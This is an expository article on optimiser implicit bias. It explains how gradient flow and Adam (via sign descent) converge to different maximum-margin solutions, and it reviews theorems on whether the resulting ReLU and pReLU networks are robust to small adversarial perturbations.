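# The implicit bias of Adam and whether gradient-flow robustness results apply to it

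## Background on optimisers, margins and adversarial examples

An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs match a set of labelled examples. Networks often have more weights than training examples, so a great many settings of the weights match the examples perfectly. An optimiser's implicit bias is its tendency to reach particular settings among these, even though no explicit term in the training objective favours them. Settings that fit the training data equally well can behave quite differently on other inputs. Some networks fit every training image but give a wrong answer after a change to the image too small for a person to notice.

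Researchers have proved theorems about which of these solutions training reaches and how well the resulting networks withstand such changes. Most of these theorems concern gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent. However, most large models are trained with Adam or a related optimiser, and Adam's steps point in different directions from those of gradient descent.

### Gradient descent, gradient flow and Adam

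The loss L(w) is a single number that measures how badly a network with weights w does on the training set. Its gradient ∇L(w) has one entry per weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a step the other way:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here η is the learning rate. In practice people usually compute the gradient on a small random batch of examples at each step, which gives stochastic gradient descent (SGD); "full-batch" means that every step uses the whole training set. If η shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows to compensate, the sequence of weights approaches a smooth curve that solves

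dw/dt = −∇L(w)

This curve is called gradient flow. Theorists like it because the loss never rises along it, whereas a finite step can overshoot and raise the loss. Along the flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed an update that keeps two running averages for every weight. Write gₜ for the gradient at step t, and read every operation below as acting on each coordinate separately:

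mₜ = β1 mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1) gₜ

vₜ = β2 vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β2) gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β1ᵗ),  v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β2ᵗ)

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The average m smooths the gradient, and v tracks its typical squared size. The numbers β1 and β2, both between 0 and 1, set how slowly the weight on older gradients decays in each average. At the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, m averages roughly the last ten gradients, and v averages the squares of roughly the last thousand.

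The third line is the bias correction. Both averages start at zero, so early on they are too small. If the gradient had the same value g at every step, m after t steps would equal (1 − β1ᵗ) g, and dividing by 1 − β1ᵗ would recover g. Without the correction, the first step would be too large, about 3.2 times η for every weight with the usual β1 and β2.

Dividing by √v̂ removes the scale of the gradient. If every gradient were a hundred times larger, m̂ and √v̂ would both grow a hundredfold and the step would stay the same. Because this happens for each coordinate separately, a weight whose gradient is always tiny moves about as fast as one whose gradient is always large, provided neither gradient keeps changing sign. If a gradient does, its positive and negative values cancel in m̂ but not in v̂, so the step shrinks. Gradient descent would move the two weights in proportion to their gradients.

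Adam's stability constant ε, typically 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. It has almost no effect while gradients are much larger than ε. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) explain in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that once gradients fall far below ε, the denominator is nearly constant and the update becomes close to an ordinary gradient step.

Now set β1 = β2 = 0 and ε = 0. The averages forget everything except the current gradient, so m̂ₜ = gₜ and v̂ₜ = gₜ², and the update becomes

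wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η gₜ / |gₜ| = wₜ₋₁ − η sign(gₜ)

This is sign descent, in which every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount η, against the sign of its gradient. Sign descent is much easier to analyse than Adam, so a lot of theory about Adam works by showing that Adam stays close to it.

### Norms, and two kinds of steepest descent

A norm measures the size of a vector, and three norms matter here. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. For the vector (2, 1), these norms are 3, √5 ≈ 2.24 and 2, respectively.

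Each norm has a dual norm. The dual norm of z is the largest value of the inner product u·z over all vectors u whose original norm equals 1.

‖z‖* = max u·z over all u with ‖u‖ = 1

If u has ℓ2 norm at most 1, u·z is largest when u points along z, and the maximum is the ℓ2 norm of z. If u has ℓ∞ norm at most 1, each coordinate of u can be +1 or −1 independently, so the best u matches the signs of z and the maximum is the ℓ1 norm of z. If u has ℓ1 norm at most 1, the best u puts all its weight on the coordinate where z is largest in absolute value, and the maximum is the ℓ∞ norm of z. So the ℓ2 norm is dual to itself, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other.

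Gradient descent and sign descent are both forms of steepest descent, which picks, among all moves of size 1 in a given norm, the one that lowers the loss fastest. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) describes the family in these terms. The best move points along −∇L under the ℓ2 norm, which gives gradient descent, and is −sign(∇L) under the ℓ∞ norm, which gives sign descent.

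### Separable data and the margin

Take the simplest classifier. Each training example has an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ that is +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·xᵢ. The data are linearly separable if some weight vector w* gets every example right, meaning that yᵢ w*·xᵢ > 0 for all i. The usual loss for this problem is the logistic loss,

L(w) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ))

Every term in the loss is positive and shrinks towards zero as yᵢ w·xᵢ grows. Once w classifies every example correctly, doubling w doubles every yᵢ w·xᵢ and lowers the loss, so no finite w minimises it.

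Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, use this to prove briefly that the weights grow without bound. At any finite w, moving in the direction w* lowers the loss on every example, so the gradient cannot be zero there. But gradient descent with a small enough learning rate always drives the gradient of a smooth loss towards zero, which is possible only if the weights diverge.

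The length of w has no effect on the predictions, since w·x and 100 w·x have the same sign. What training decides is the direction in which w runs off. To compare directions one needs a score that ignores length, and the normalised margin is such a score:

γ(w) = minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ / ‖w‖

The margin of a linear classifier with weights w is the smallest value of y(w·x) over the training examples (x, y), divided by the norm of w. The ℓ2-margin uses the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ∞-margin uses the ℓ∞ norm, and the two can rank classifiers differently. Suppose the training set is the single input (2, 1) with label +1. The weight vector (2, 1) has a larger ℓ2-margin than (1, 1), at 2.24 compared with 2.12, but a smaller ℓ∞-margin, at 2.5 compared with 3. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent moves along (2, 1) in this example and sign descent moves along (1, 1).

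The central theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers every linearly separable dataset. Under logistic loss, and under other losses with the same exponential tail, full-batch gradient descent with a small enough fixed learning rate behaves as

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows much more slowly

where ŵ points in the direction with the largest ℓ2-margin. So w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to the maximum-margin direction, the one that a support vector machine finds by solving for it explicitly. The starting point does not affect the limit, and neither does the learning rate, as long as it is small enough.

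Convergence is very slow, though. For almost every dataset, the distance to the limiting direction shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, while the loss falls like 1/t. Halving that distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps, so a theorem about the limit may describe a classifier that no actual training run gets close to. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar slow drift when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training error fell from 0.07% to zero. Over the same period, the weight norm they tracked rose from 20.3 to 27.5 and the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%.

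### Homogeneous networks and KKT points

Much of this carries over to networks whose output scales in a simple way with the weights. Take a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms,

f(x; θ) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x)

where θ collects all the weights, each wⱼ belongs to one neuron of the hidden layer, and ReLU is the function max(0, z). Multiply every weight by c > 0. One factor of c comes out of the max and another comes from aⱼ, so the output grows by c². In general a network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c to the power L. ReLU networks of any depth qualify if they have no bias terms, with L equal to the number of layers.

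Rescaling the weights of such a network never changes the sign of its output, so only the direction of θ matters. The normalised margin becomes minᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) / ‖θ‖ᴸ, where the power L makes the scale cancel. Maximising this margin under the ℓ2 norm is equivalent to finding the θ with the smallest ℓ2 norm that gives every example a score yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) of at least 1.

For a linear classifier that problem has one solution. For a network it is non-convex, and the theorems promise less, namely a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, or KKT point. In words, this is a θ that meets all the constraints and from which no small move, judged by slopes alone, can make the weights smaller without pushing some example's score below 1. As a formula:

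θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ), with λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 unless yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) = 1

Only the examples with a score of exactly 1 constrain the solution, and the weights are a weighted sum of their gradients ∇f(xᵢ), taken with respect to the weights. In the linear case ∇f(xᵢ) is xᵢ, so w is a combination of training inputs. In the two-layer ReLU network, each neuron's weight vector wⱼ is a combination of the training inputs on which neuron j is active. The proofs in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) start from this fact and work with the neurons directly.

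Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that gradient flow leads to KKT points of the ℓ2 margin problem. They assume that the training loss at some point falls low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the ℓ2-margin never decreases, the weights grow to infinity, and any direction the weights settle towards is the direction of a KKT point. A KKT point need not have the largest margin, or even a locally largest one, and Lyu and Li remark that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent misses the largest margin. Their proof for gradient descent with finite steps requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLU, and this is one reason so many later results are about gradient flow.

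### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make image classifiers fail by adding a perturbation that a person could hardly see, and named the perturbed inputs adversarial examples. They used an optimisation procedure to search for the most damaging perturbation. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read but left accuracy at 51%. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because these networks are close to linear. Earlier explanations had pointed to nonlinearity and overfitting.

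The robust radius of a classifier at an input x is the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class:

robust radius at x = min ‖δ‖ over all δ for which x + δ gets a different class from x

The robust radius also depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ radius of r means that changing every pixel by less than r cannot alter the answer, while an ℓ2 radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Computing the radius exactly is hard for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius, but a lower bound requires a proof. The radius measures changes to the input, while the margin is normalised by the size of the weights, so they are different quantities. In some networks, though, a large ℓ2-margin gives a lower bound on the ℓ2 robust radius at the training points.

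Soudry and colleagues already had evidence that their theorem would not extend to Adam. They stretched one coordinate of a two-dimensional dataset by a factor of 20 and trained the same linear classifier with both algorithms. Gradient descent moved towards the largest ℓ2-margin, as predicted. Adam also separated the data, but after two million epochs it had settled on a different line. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) later proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam with ε = 0 is biased towards the largest ℓ∞-margin. Adam and its close relatives are, according to Gronich and Vardi, "used near-universally" for training large language models and vision transformers. The robustness theorems start from a KKT point of the ℓ2 problem because gradient flow leads there. If Adam leads elsewhere, it is unclear which of their conclusions still apply to the networks people train in practice.

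## What has been proved about robustness under gradient flow

Gradient flow has been proved to produce non-robust networks in some settings and robust ones in others. For two-layer ReLU networks on certain high-dimensional data, it ends at a network that small perturbations can fool, even though a much more robust network of the same kind exists. With a different activation function and nearly the same data, it ends close to the most robust classifier possible. All of these theorems are about perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm, and nearly all assume idealised data in which the inputs, or groups of inputs, are close to orthogonal.

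### Where the weights end up

The first proofs of fragility analyze the network at the end of training. Lyu and Li had shown that if the weights of a homogeneous network converge in direction, the limit is the direction of a KKT point of the ℓ2-margin problem. They left open whether the direction converges. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional Convergence and Alignment in Deep Learning*, proved that the direction θ/‖θ‖ does converge under gradient flow.

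Later papers combine the two results into one theorem for homogeneous ReLU networks trained with the logistic loss or the exponential loss, exp(−y f(x)). If gradient flow brings the loss low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, the weights converge in direction to a KKT point. The theorem requires nothing else of the data, the network's width or the starting point.

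The robustness of a homogeneous network depends only on the direction of its weights, so theorists can prove that gradient flow ends at a fragile network by proving that every KKT point is fragile, without having to follow the training path.

### Nearly orthogonal training data

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir took this shortcut in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. Their inputs are d-dimensional vectors of length √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. The inner product of any two different inputs is small compared with d, which makes the inputs nearly orthogonal. Random vectors of this length have that property with high probability. The network has any number of hidden neurons, each with a bias bⱼ:

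f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

A bias in the hidden layer does not spoil homogeneity, since doubling every weight and every bias still multiplies the output by four.

Inputs of length √d are at most 2√d apart, so no network that separates two classes of them can have robust radii much larger than √d. A simple construction comes within a constant factor of this limit. It gives each training example its own neuron, which points along that example and has a negative bias, so that it switches on only for that example. If the inputs are exactly orthogonal, the neuron for xⱼ has wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d, bⱼ = −1 and aⱼ = yⱼ. Then wⱼ·x + bⱼ is 2 − 1 = 1 on xⱼ and 0 − 1 = −1 on every other example. Each wⱼ has length 2/√d, so an example has to move by at least √d/2 to switch its own neuron off or any other neuron on, and no smaller change alters its predicted class.

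If we halve the weights and drop the biases, so that wⱼ = xⱼ/d and bⱼ = 0, every example still gets a score yᵢf(xᵢ) of exactly 1. But each example is now at the threshold of all the other neurons, so one perturbation can push it over many thresholds at once. Suppose there are d examples, half of them in each class. Adding 4/d times the sum of all the negative inputs to a positive example makes each of the d/2 negative neurons output 4/d. These outputs add up to 2, so f falls from 1 to −1. The perturbation has length 2√2 whatever d is. With d = 10,000, a perturbation of length 2.83 is enough to flip the sign of f in the network without biases, while the network with biases withstands any perturbation shorter than 50.

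The fragile network still has the larger ℓ2-margin. Biases count towards the norm of the weights, and the robust network needs a large bias in every neuron. A neuron's norm also depends on how its size is split between the two layers, so a fair comparison uses the split that gives the smallest norm. With d = 10,000, the squared norm of all the weights is then about 20,000 for the robust network and 200 for the fragile one. Both networks give every example a score of 1, so the fragile network's ℓ2-margin is 100 times larger. Yet its nearest training point is much closer to the decision boundary, which cannot happen when a linear classifier has the larger ℓ2-margin.

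The main theorem covers every KKT point. Let m be the number of training examples and s the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. The theorem requires that

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(s + 1))

and that each class holds at least a fixed share of the examples. Then a single vector z = c Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with c > 0, works against the whole training set. Subtracting z from any positive example flips its class, and so does adding z to any negative example. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m), and the constant grows as the share of the smaller class shrinks.

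The proof starts from the KKT condition for a single neuron:

wⱼ = aⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ σ′ᵢⱼ xᵢ

Here σ′ᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active on xᵢ and 0 if it is inactive. At the threshold, where ReLU has no derivative, σ′ᵢⱼ can be any value from 0 to 1. The left-hand side is the derivative of half the squared ℓ2 norm, so the formula is specific to that norm.

If aⱼ is positive, the formula makes wⱼ a sum of positive examples with plus signs and negative examples with minus signs. The vector z has the same pattern of signs. In the inner product wⱼ·z, the product of each input with itself contributes a term proportional to d, and these terms all have the same sign. The cross-terms between different inputs have size at most s, and the limit on m keeps them from cancelling the main terms. So wⱼ·z is at least zero for every neuron with a positive output weight and at most zero for every neuron with a negative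 one.

The proof then subtracts z from a positive example. The example's score was exactly 1, because under these assumptions every training example lies exactly on the margin. (If some example had a score above 1, its λ would be zero and the other examples would have to supply its score. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, one of those examples would need a λ so large that its own score also exceeded 1, but then its λ would have to be zero too.) Subtracting z cannot raise the input to any positive neuron, so the positive part of the output does not grow, but it does raise the inputs to the negative neurons. Some of these may be inactive at first, so the proof applies z in two stages. One part of z brings every negative neuron up to its threshold, and the rest increases their combined output by at least 2, which is possible because they must be strong enough to give the negative examples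 a score of 1. The output therefore ends at −1 or below.

The length of z depends on how many examples the theorem allows. If the inner products stay bounded as d grows, m can be proportional to d, and z has constant length, as in the example above. Random inputs have inner products of order √d log d, so the theorem covers only about √d / log d of them. The length of z is then d^(1/4) up to logarithmic factors, which is still much smaller than √d when d is large.

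Because z depends only on the training data, the same perturbation works on every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow might reach, whatever its width. This fits earlier observations that a single perturbation can fool a network on many images and that perturbations can carry over from one network to another.

The theorem requires fewer examples than dimensions and covers only perturbations of training examples. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir tested the first restriction by training networks of width 1,000 on random inputs in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, with up to d^1.5 examples. They built z from the examples whose scores were within 10% of the smallest. In every setting with more examples than the theorem allows, that group contained at least 92% of the training set, and a perturbation along z much shorter than √d flipped all of it. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.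 To get close to a KKT point, they trained far past the point where ordinary training stops, until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, with a learning rate that rose by 10% every 100 steps.

### Clustered data and accuracy on new inputs

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limits. Their data fall into k clusters, each with a centre of length √d and a single label. An example is a cluster centre plus Gaussian noise whose standard deviation σ in each coordinate is at most about 1. Only the centres have to be nearly orthogonal, so the training set can be far larger than the number of dimensions. With s now standing for the largest absolute inner product between two centres, the exact condition is

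k (s + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1) / 10

The training set must also have at least k ln² d examples, enough to include every cluster. The network is again a two-layer ReLU network with biases, and it can have any width. The result holds for any starting point from which gradient flow reaches a low loss.

With high probability over the training set, every KKT point then classifies almost all new examples from these clusters correctly. This holds even if the network has far more weights than training examples, so gradient flow does not overfit harmfully. Yet a single vector proportional to Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ, where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j and yⱼ its label, flips the predicted class of almost every new example. If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, the vector's length is at most a constant times √(d/k). A different network, with one neuron per cluster and a negative bias in each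 neuron, is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of length √d/8.

Frei and colleagues explain the fragility by comparing the trained network with a linear classifier that has weights w = (1/d) Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ. If the centres are orthogonal, this classifier gives every centre a score of 1, and ‖w‖ = √(k/d). A perturbation of length √(d/k) along w is therefore enough to bring the score to zero. Near any given input, the robust network is sensitive only to changes in the direction of one cluster centre, while the linear classifier is sensitive to changes in all k directions. The proof shows that networks at KKT points are also sensitive to all k directions, even though they are not linear.

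The condition above holds for d = 1,000,000, k = 1,600 orthogonal clusters and σ = 0.001. The centres then have length 1,000. The linear classifier fails at a perturbation of length 25, and the robust network withstands one of length 125. For the trained ReLU network, the theorem gives a perturbation length that depends on d and k in the same way as for the linear classifier, but it doesn't specify the constant factor.

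The comparison works only when the dimension is this large. With d = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, the condition allows at most 26 clusters. The linear classifier then needs a perturbation of about 20, which is more than the 12.5 guaranteed for the robust network, so the two bounds no longer show a gap. A CIFAR10 image has only 3,072 coordinates, so the theorem is best read as describing how robustness scales as the dimension and the number of clusters grow.

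The fragility does not come from the data. When the noise is as small as in this example, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example is also accurate on new inputs, and changing its prediction takes a perturbation of order √d.

### Neuron alignment at the start of training

These proofs show that the final network is fragile but don't identify which classifier it computes. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, look for that classifier by studying early training. They use nearly the same clusters but make the centres exactly orthogonal. They also divide every length by √d, so the centres have length 1. Their networks have no bias terms. The initial weights are very small, and each neuron starts with |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖.

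While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero on every input, and each example has about the same influence on the gradient. For the exponential loss, gradient flow on a ReLU network is then approximately

dwⱼ/dt ≈ aⱼ Σ yᵢxᵢ, summed over the examples on which neuron j is active

Since |aⱼ| equals ‖wⱼ‖, the right-hand side is proportional to the length of the neuron's weight vector, so the direction of wⱼ turns at a speed that does not depend on that length. The length grows exponentially from a tiny starting value, so smaller initial weights give the directions more time to settle before the output becomes large enough to matter. This alignment phase lasts for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial scale. In the fitting phase that follows, the neurons grow and the loss falls while the directions stay largely the same.

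A neuron with a positive output weight turns towards the sum of the positive examples on which it is active, minus the negative ones. Min and Vidal proved, for a simplified training set made up of the k centres, that a positive neuron which comes close to the average direction of the positive centres stays close to it until the alignment phase ends. The same holds for negative neurons and the average of the negative centres. If every neuron that matters ends up in one of these two directions, a network with thousands of neurons computes the same function as a network with two, up to scale:

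F(x) = max(0, Σ₊ μⱼ·x) − max(0, Σ₋ μⱼ·x)

The first sum runs over the positive clusters and the second over the negative ones. F classifies new examples accurately when the noise is small, but a perturbation slightly longer than 1/√k flips its prediction on almost all of them. F is robust to any slightly shorter perturbation. With 1,600 clusters, the critical length is 0.025. Multiplying by √d to undo the rescaling gives 25 in the million-dimensional example, the same as for the linear classifier.

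Min and Vidal conjectured, but did not prove, that training ends near F. They supported this with SGD runs on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, in which the trained ReLU networks came close to F. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) then proved a version of the conjecture in *Feature Averaging*, for gradient descent with finite steps. They assume the logistic loss, small random initial weights, exactly orthogonal cluster centres of length √d, and noise of standard deviation 1, and they train only the hidden layer, keeping the output weights fixed. They show that each neuron's weight vector ends up close to a nearly equally weighted average of cluster centres, and that the network is not robust to perturbations of order √(d/k).

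Li and colleagues also proved that more detailed labels remove the problem. If the same kind of network is trained to predict the cluster instead of the class, it learns the centres separately. Combining its outputs into two classes then gives a classifier with a robust radius of order √d, which is the best possible order. The data and the training method are the same in both cases, so the fragility depends on the labels as well as on the optimiser.

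### An activation function that reverses the result

Min and Vidal found another remedy, which leaves the labels alone and replaces ReLU with a polynomial ReLU, or pReLU. Neuron j now contributes

aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x)ᵖ / ‖wⱼ‖ᵖ⁻¹

to the output. Setting p = 1 gives back ReLU. For an input of length 1, a pReLU neuron's contribution equals that of a ReLU neuron multiplied by cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between x and wⱼ. A neuron with large p therefore responds weakly to inputs that are far from its own direction. The division by ‖wⱼ‖ᵖ⁻¹ keeps the network homogeneous of degree 2.

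The same cosine factor appears in the alignment phase. A positive neuron now turns towards a weighted sum of the examples on which it is active. Each example's weight is cosᵖ⁻¹ of its angle to the neuron, so the closest examples count most. Suppose a neuron lies in the plane of two positive centres, at 30° from μ₁ and 60° from μ₂. With p = 1 the two centres count equally and their sum lies at 45° from each, so the neuron turns away from μ₁ and towards the average. With p = 3 the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the sum lies 18° from μ₁ and the neuron turns towards μ₁. With p = 2 the sum points exactly along the neuron, which does not turn. A neuron's initial lean towards one centre grows when p is above 2 and fades when p is below 2.

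Comparing weight norms gives the same threshold. Suppose there are 100 orthogonal positive centres of length 1, and each needs a score of 1. A single neuron along their average has a cosine of 0.1 with every centre. If its norm is split evenly between the two layers, it needs a squared weight norm of 20 when p = 1 and 2,000 when p = 3. A hundred separate neurons, one per centre, need a total of 200 for any p. The single neuron therefore has the larger ℓ2-margin under ReLU (p = 1), the separate neurons have the larger margin under pReLU with p = 3, and the two tie at p = 2. This comparison covers only two candidate solutions and is not Min and Vidal's argument, but it suggests that the activation affects which solution is favoured at the end of training as well as at the start.

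If each neuron learns one centre, the network computes a multiple of

F⁽ᵖ⁾(x) = Σ₊ max(0, μⱼ·x)ᵖ − Σ₋ max(0, μⱼ·x)ᵖ

For p ≥ 2 and small enough noise, F⁽ᵖ⁾ is robust to nearly every perturbation shorter than √2/2 ≈ 0.71, regardless of the number of clusters. With 1,600 clusters, this bound is about 28 times the robust radius of F.

*Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves a limit on how robust any classifier can be when the cluster centres are orthogonal and have length 1. Under perturbations of length √2/2, every classifier misclassifies at least a fraction of examples equal to the smaller class's share of the clusters. The centres are √2 apart, so a perturbation of this length can move an example halfway to a cluster of the other class. The classifier that is most accurate on unperturbed data nearly reaches this limit when the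 dimension is high or the noise is low. In effect, it gives each input the label of the nearest cluster centre.

The same paper proves that gradient flow on a pReLU network with p > 2 converges to a nearly optimal robust classifier. The theorem assumes little noise, equally many training examples from each cluster, small initial weights with |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖, and a further condition on the initialisation. It also uses the squared loss, ½(y − f(x))², because the last phase of training is harder to analyse with the logistic loss. The squared loss penalises scores far above 1, so it does not drive the weights to grow without bound. The KKT theorem therefore does not apply, and the proof has to track the neurons through training.

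The proof shows that the trained network comes close to F⁽ᵖ⁾ and then converts that closeness into a robust radius. If the network, suitably rescaled, differs from F⁽ᵖ⁾ by at most ν on all inputs of length 1, then it withstands perturbations of length

(√2 − 8ν^(1/p)) / 2

on almost all new examples. With p = 3, a difference of 0.001 guarantees a radius of only 0.31, and a difference of one in a million guarantees 0.67. The network has to match F⁽ᵖ⁾ very closely before the guarantee approaches the optimum.

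Other changes to the architecture do not have the same effect. Min and Vidal trained several classifiers on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, using SGD with small initial weights. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a network with tanh activations and a linear classifier all failed to become robust. The pReLU network with p = 3 came close to the best possible radius. A robust ReLU network does exist for these data, but it relies on carefully chosen biases that gradient flow does not find.

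The earlier of the two papers also tested pReLU on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the digits labelled odd or even. Robust accuracy rose with p. The theorems do not cover this result, because Min and Vidal trained these networks with Adam from initial weights of ordinary size and attacked them with ℓ∞ perturbations. The neurons also did not align with individual digits. Min and Vidal suspect that robust accuracy rose because the features in the hidden layer were more varied. They measured this variety but did not analyse it theoretically.

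### How long the limit takes to arrive

Soudry and colleagues had shown that gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches its limit very slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved a similar delay for robustness in about the smallest ReLU network that can show it. The inputs are single numbers, the training set is −1 with label −1 and +1 with label +1, and the network has two neurons with fixed output weights:

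f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

In this case the implicit bias favours robustness. Once the exponential loss, averaged over the two examples, falls below 0.5, gradient flow converges to a direction that puts the decision boundary at 0. Both training points then have a robust radius of 1, the best possible.

Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate of at most 0.5 has the same limit but approaches it very slowly. For almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5, the gap between the robust radius and 1 shrinks like 1/ln t after t steps. Late in training, each neuron is active on only one of the two examples, and the decision boundary lies at

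x = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the initial weights. The denominator grows only like ln t, because the gradients shrink exponentially as the scores rise. Gradient flow slows down in the same way, with t as continuous time, so finite steps do not cause the slowdown.

A common initialisation sets the biases to zero, which puts the boundary at exactly 0 before training starts. Training moves it away from the optimum, then slowly brings it back. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran gradient descent 10,000 times from such starting points, and 2,368 of the runs learned to classify both examples. In about a tenth of these, the numerator ended up at 1 or more in absolute value. In those runs, bringing the radius within 0.01 of the optimum requires a denominator of about 100, which would take roughly e¹⁰⁰ steps, or more than 10⁴³.

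Smorodinsky and colleagues describe this rate as "prohibitively slow", and it is for near-perfect robustness, but the network can reach most of the best possible radius much sooner. When the numerator is 1, a million steps at a learning rate of 0.05 leave the boundary a little less than 0.1 from its best position, so the network already has more than 90% of that radius. In this example, the slow rate reduces robustness by a modest amount for a very long time. Whether larger networks lose more is an open question. The authors expect the same slow dynamics to appear inside them but prove nothing about that case.

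Some variants of gradient descent avoid the slowdown by increasing the step size as the loss falls, and for linear classifiers they provably reach the maximum margin much faster. Smorodinsky and colleagues caution that in nonlinear networks these variants may not keep the implicit bias of plain gradient descent. They raise the same concern about Adam, which has a different bias, so guarantees proved for gradient flow may not apply to it.

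### Two routes to a proof

The results of Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir and of Frei and colleagues use the KKT conditions, which describe the end of training. Their proofs require a homogeneous network, a loss with an exponential tail, and a training run that at some point classifies every example correctly. They cover networks of any width and any starting point that leads to such a run, but give no information about how long training must continue before the conclusion holds. The optimiser affects these proofs only by determining the margin problem whose KKT points the weights approach, but the later steps depend on that problem because it gives the formula for each neuron's weights.

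Li and colleagues, and Min and Vidal, base their results on neuron alignment, which happens at the start of training. Their proofs need small initial weights and data simple enough that every neuron can be tracked. They do not need a KKT point, so they can handle the squared loss and describe the network after a finite number of steps. They also identify the classifier that training produces, which revealed the effect of changing the activation. Li and colleagues argue that averaging of this kind may appear even in networks that are far from any KKT point. These proofs depend on the optimiser throughout, because they use the gradient flow equation to describe how each neuron's direction changes.

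## The margin that full-batch Adam maximises on separable data

The clearest results about which margin Adam maximises are for full-batch training of a linear classifier with ε = 0. If the step sizes shrink to zero slowly enough, the ℓ∞-margin converges to its maximum. The reason is easiest to see in sign descent, where the proof takes a few lines.

### Steepest descent in any norm

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that on linearly separable data with the exponential loss, steepest descent in any norm converges to the maximum margin measured in that norm, from any starting point, if the steps are small enough. For the ℓ2 norm, this is the result of Soudry and colleagues for gradient descent. For the ℓ1 norm, each step changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry. The boosting algorithm AdaBoost can be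 described this way, and earlier work had shown that it maximises the ℓ1-margin when its steps are small. For the ℓ∞ norm, steepest descent is a form of sign descent and maximises the ℓ∞-margin, which *Flavors of Margin* (2024) calls the ℓ1 margin, apparently after the dual norm.

A small example shows how different the solutions can be. Suppose the training examples are (2, −1, 0.1) and (−1, 4, 0.1), both with label +1. Each of the first two features has the same sign as the label on only one example, while the third is small but has the same sign as the label on both.

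| Weights | Favoured by | ℓ2-margin | ℓ∞-margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.6, 0.097) | gradient descent | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0.6, 1) | sign descent | 0.98 | 1.50 |

Raising the third weight to 1 doesn't change the ℓ∞ norm, because the first weight is already that large. But it increases the ℓ2 norm a lot and raises the scores only slightly. So sign descent gives the weak feature as much weight as the strongest one, while gradient descent gives it almost none.

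Sign descent moves all three weights by the same amount at each step, but the second weight ends up smaller than the others because its gradient changes sign whenever the first example's loss crosses four times the second example's. Late in training, the second weight therefore rises in about four steps out of five and falls in the other, so its net speed is 0.6 times that of the other two weights.

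The theorem depends on the loss having no finite minimiser. Gunasekar and colleagues found that the solution under the squared loss depends on the step size, and that even vanishingly small steps need not lead to the solution closest to the starting point in the chosen norm.

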